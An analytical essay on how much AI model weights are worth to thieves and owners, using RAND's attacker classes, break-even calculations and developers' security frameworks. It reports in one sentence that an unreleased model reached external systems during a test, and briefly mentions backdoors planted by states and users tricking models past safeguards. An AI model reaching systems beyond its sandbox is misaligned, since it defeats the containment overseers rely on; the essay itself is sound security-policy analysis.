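A company deciding how well to guard a model needs to know who would find it worth stealing. One way to judge this is to compare the value of the weights with the cost of stealing them. On that test, foreign intelligence agencies can seem to have little reason to steal a model valued at the cost of its final training run, but strong reason to steal the same model if it is valued at its total development cost.

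### Five classes of attacker

In its 2024 study, RAND sorted attacks on AI companies into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) after consulting experts in security, intelligence and AI. Each class has an upper limit on people, time and money.

| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
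| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

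OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money but can already reach sensitive systems. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have state infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks. The leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND paired each class with a security level, so that a company at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 attacks.

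The budgets have not changed since. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's definitions unchanged in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit industry group, keeps the $1 billion budget for OC5. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (August 2026) still gives a budget of $10,000 for OC2.

The same money probably buys more hacking than it did in 2024. RAND cited a typical price of $500,000 for a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. In the controlled test described earlier, an open-weight model built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each. Those attacks were much easier because they exploited flaws with known fixes. Still, if AI makes attacks cheaper, an OC2 budget may now pay for some operations that RAND placed in OC3.

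### The attacker's test

For an attacker who cares only about money, an attempt pays if

chance of success × value of the weights > cost of the attempt

Dividing the cost by the value gives the break-even chance, the lowest chance of success at which the attempt is worth making.

Consider­ing only its final run, a closed model with the same costs as DeepSeek-V3 would cost $5.6 million. Lambert's estimates put the cost at up to $38 million with experiments and a year's pay, and about $500 million with everything the company did that year. The table gives the break-even chance for an attacker in each class who spends that class's full budget.

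| Cost of the operation | Weights worth $5.6 million | $38 million | $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (OC2) | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.002% |
| $1 million (OC3) | 18% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| $10 million (OC4) | Never pays | 26% | 2% |
| $1 billion (OC5) | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

If the weights are worth $5.6 million, a theft that costs $10 million loses money even if it is certain to succeed. If they are worth $500 million, the same theft is profitable once its chance of success exceeds 2%. The model, the company and the attackers are the same in both cases, but a security team that used the lower figure would prepare for criminals and insiders and aim for SL3, while one that used the higher figure would prepare for intelligence agencies and aim for SL4.

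Level 4 security places a heavier burden on a company than level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the protection of algorithmic insights, expect level 3 to noticeably constrain daily work. They expect level 4 to change how a company operates, with shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They think protecting weights interferes less with productivity, because a company can keep them in one place.

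The value of stolen weights to a thief may differ from both of the owner's figures. In the opening example, a rival would have to spend $25 million to build an equivalent model if it knew the recipe, and $200 million if it didn't. A $10 million operation to steal the weights would therefore break even at a 40% chance of success for the informed rival and 5% for the other. Using the owner's costs instead, $50 million for the final training run or $500 million in total, would give 20% or 2%.

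The test also leaves out punishment. If an American court imposed the maximum fine of three times the secret's value to the thief, a one-in-five chance of conviction after a successful theft would raise the 2% break-even to 5%. Above a one-in-three chance, the expected fine would exceed the gain, so the theft would lose money whatever the secret was worth. Real fines can be much lower, as Hytera's was, and a foreign government is unlikely to pay one.

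The cost of an attack by a state is uncertain too. RAND warns against counting the full cost of developing the attack, because intelligence agencies reuse the tools they build. The $10 million is also an upper limit. If an agency needed only $2 million of new spending, stealing even the $5.6 million model would be worth the expense at a 36% chance of success.

### What the owner stands to lose

The owner's calculation has the same form:

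benefit of a security measure = fall in the chance of theft × loss if the theft happens

When a model's weights are stolen, the owner loses sales, and its lead shrinks if the theft lets the thief release its next model sooner. The owner doesn't have to pay to rebuild the model, because it still has a copy.

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical $500 million model can buy a security programme for $20 million that cuts the chance of theft over the next year from 10% to 2%. If the owner counts only the $50 million final run as the loss, that 8-point reduction is worth $4 million, and the owner turns the programme down. If the owner counts the full $500 million, the reduction is worth $40 million, and the owner buys the programme.

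Suppose the model earns $100 million a month after running costs, and that in four months most of its customers will switch to a free model even if nothing is stolen. The real loss then depends on what the thief does.

| What the thief does | Owner's loss | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Never uses the weights | $0 | $0 |
| Sells a cheaper service and takes a quarter of the owner's earnings for four months | $100 million | $8 million |
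| Does the same, and launches its own next model two months early, which costs the owner half its earnings for those months | $200 million | $16 million |
| Posts the weights online, so that many competitors take three quarters of the earnings for four months | $300 million | $24 million |

Only the last case justifies spending the $20 million. An owner who used total development cost would overspend here, but could just as easily underspend with a longer lead or higher earnings. For example, a small model that cost $50 million to develop might earn far more than that in a year.

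The thief's valuation still matters to the owner because it affects the chance of an attack. RAND estimates how feasible each technique is for a single operation, and notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a model is valuable enough to attract ten independent operations in a year, each with a 2% chance of success, the owner faces an 18% chance of losing the weights. The owner therefore needs two figures, one for what the weights are worth to likely thieves and one for what it would lose in a theft.

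The cost of the final run is a good estimate of the loss in one situation, where an attacker destroys every copy of the weights. The owner would still have the recipe, the data and the staff, so it would have to pay to repeat the run but not the experiments that led to it. It would also lose sales in the meantime.

Even a company that calculates its own loss correctly may spend too little on security from society's point of view. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons: companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromised AI system, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. To illustrate the first, Nevo describes a foreign government planting a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime. The flaw doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

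Nevo also estimates that data centres secure enough to resist OC5 would cost tens of billions of dollars. At $10 billion, they would have to prevent 20 otherwise certain thefts of $500 million models to pay for themselves. Development cost alone can hardly justify that expense, even if the data centres protect many models over many years. Nevo proposes that the American government lead their construction for national security reasons.

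### States may not count in dollars

An intelligence agency doesn't have to recover its costs, but a model's weights have to be worth more to it than whatever else it could steal with the same budget. If it can run 100 OC4 operations a year, the weights only have to be worth more than the hundredth-ranked target on its list. An OC5 operation at full budget costs as much as all 100 combined, so the weights would have to be worth much more to justify one.

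Budgets limit what states can attempt. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends roughly $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. A theft costing $10 million to carry out would use 1% to 3% of that amount, while one costing $1 billion would exceed it. The United States gave its military at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, plus $2.6 billion for training.

Thiergart and colleagues nevertheless designed their draft standard to defend against attackers with up to $1 billion, although an attack costing that much would not pay at any value in the table. Their main concern is a company close to automating AI research, whose models would be worth more for its own research than for sale to customers. Under the earlier formula, a rival that spends $500 million a month on research and already has good AI tools could gain about $10.8 billion by stealing a model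 that makes research five times as fast. A $1 billion operation would then pay if its chance of success were at least just over 9%.

States may also want to stop a rival from having such a model. Thiergart (2025) argued in the conference talk *Security* that the incentive for sabotage would rise steeply once AI systems did much of the research, especially if two countries were nearly level. Training cost does not measure how much a government would value setting its rival back by several months.

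### Harm outside both measures

According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), people who obtain a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards and use its most dangerous abilities. Thiergart considered such misuse much worse than the loss of expensive intellectual property. The victims of a resulting attack might have no connection to the owner or the thief, so neither the cost of the final run nor total development cost includes their losses.

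If a theft adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. That is twice the hypothetical model's total development cost and 20 times the cost of its final training run. Nobody knows the real probability, but this kind of harm can easily outweigh everything else in the calculation.

A dangerous model can also be cheap to produce. If R1's weights had been kept private, a valuer who counted only the $294,000 of computing that turned V3 into R1 would conclude that a $1 million operation to steal them could never pay off. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that inexpensive post-training techniques could let small teams, or even individuals, make publicly available models considerably more capable.

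A model's replacement cost falls quickly, but its abilities stay the same. If a $160 million run costs only $27 million to replace a year later, the chance of success at which a $10 million theft breaks even rises from 6% to 37%. Anyone who set security by replacement cost would relax it over that year, though the model could do as much damage as before. Relaxing it makes some sense once dangerous people can get an equally capable model elsewhere, because guarding one copy then prevents less harm. But $27 million is still far more than most criminals can afford.

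Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what it would take to protect an insight against each class of attacker, and leave companies to decide which insights are worth protecting. They decline to quantify the impact of stolen insights. A footnote cites the $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 alongside far larger estimates of the company's hardware spending, but their method doesn't require them to choose among these numbers, and they don't.

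### Developers set security by capability

The leading American developers decide how well to protect a model's weights mainly based on what the model can do. Google recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability, using RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar list of recommendations for the whole industry.

| Developer | What the model can do | Recommended protection of weights |
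|---|---|---|
| Google | Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | SL2 plus extra measures |
| Google | Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 |
| Google | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 |
| Anthropic | Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
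| Anthropic | Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Roughly SL4 |

None of these lists includes the cost of training a model, so two models with the same abilities would need the same protection even if one had cost $5.6 million and the other $500 million. Google does weigh the drawbacks of security, which can slow its research. For cyberattacks, it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model, but it judges that automated defences could limit the damage and that stricter security isn't worth the harm to innovation.

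The developers also consider who would benefit from a theft. Google recommends less than SL3 for weapons of mass destruction because the people who would gain most from the model's help have few or moderate resources, and so are unlikely to be able to mount an OC3 attack. Anthropic recommends SL4 for new chemical and biological weapons because it is considering richer thieves, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Both companies work out which attackers matter from the danger the model poses, rather than from its price as in the attacker's test.

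These recommendations are weaker than they look. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its list unilaterally, and Google says its levels will work only if the whole field adopts them. Google may also accept weaker security if similar models elsewhere are no better protected. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised an earlier Anthropic policy for giving only a vague estimate of the resources needed to protect weights, with no measurable threshold.

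OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also bases safeguards on capability. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. The 2025 version requires security controls for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this version did not yet specify the response to Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

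California and New York laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is a measure closer to cost. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell below it, so it is a poor guide to which weights are dangerous.

Commercial value can still justify more protection than a model's dangers do. Google notes that other security considerations may lead it to exceed the levels in its framework. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous misuse by many people was more likely to come from tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. That may be right about weapons, but it doesn't address a competitor willing to bribe an engineer. If the weights are worth $160 million to that competitor, a $1 million bribe breaks even at about a 0.6% chance of success.
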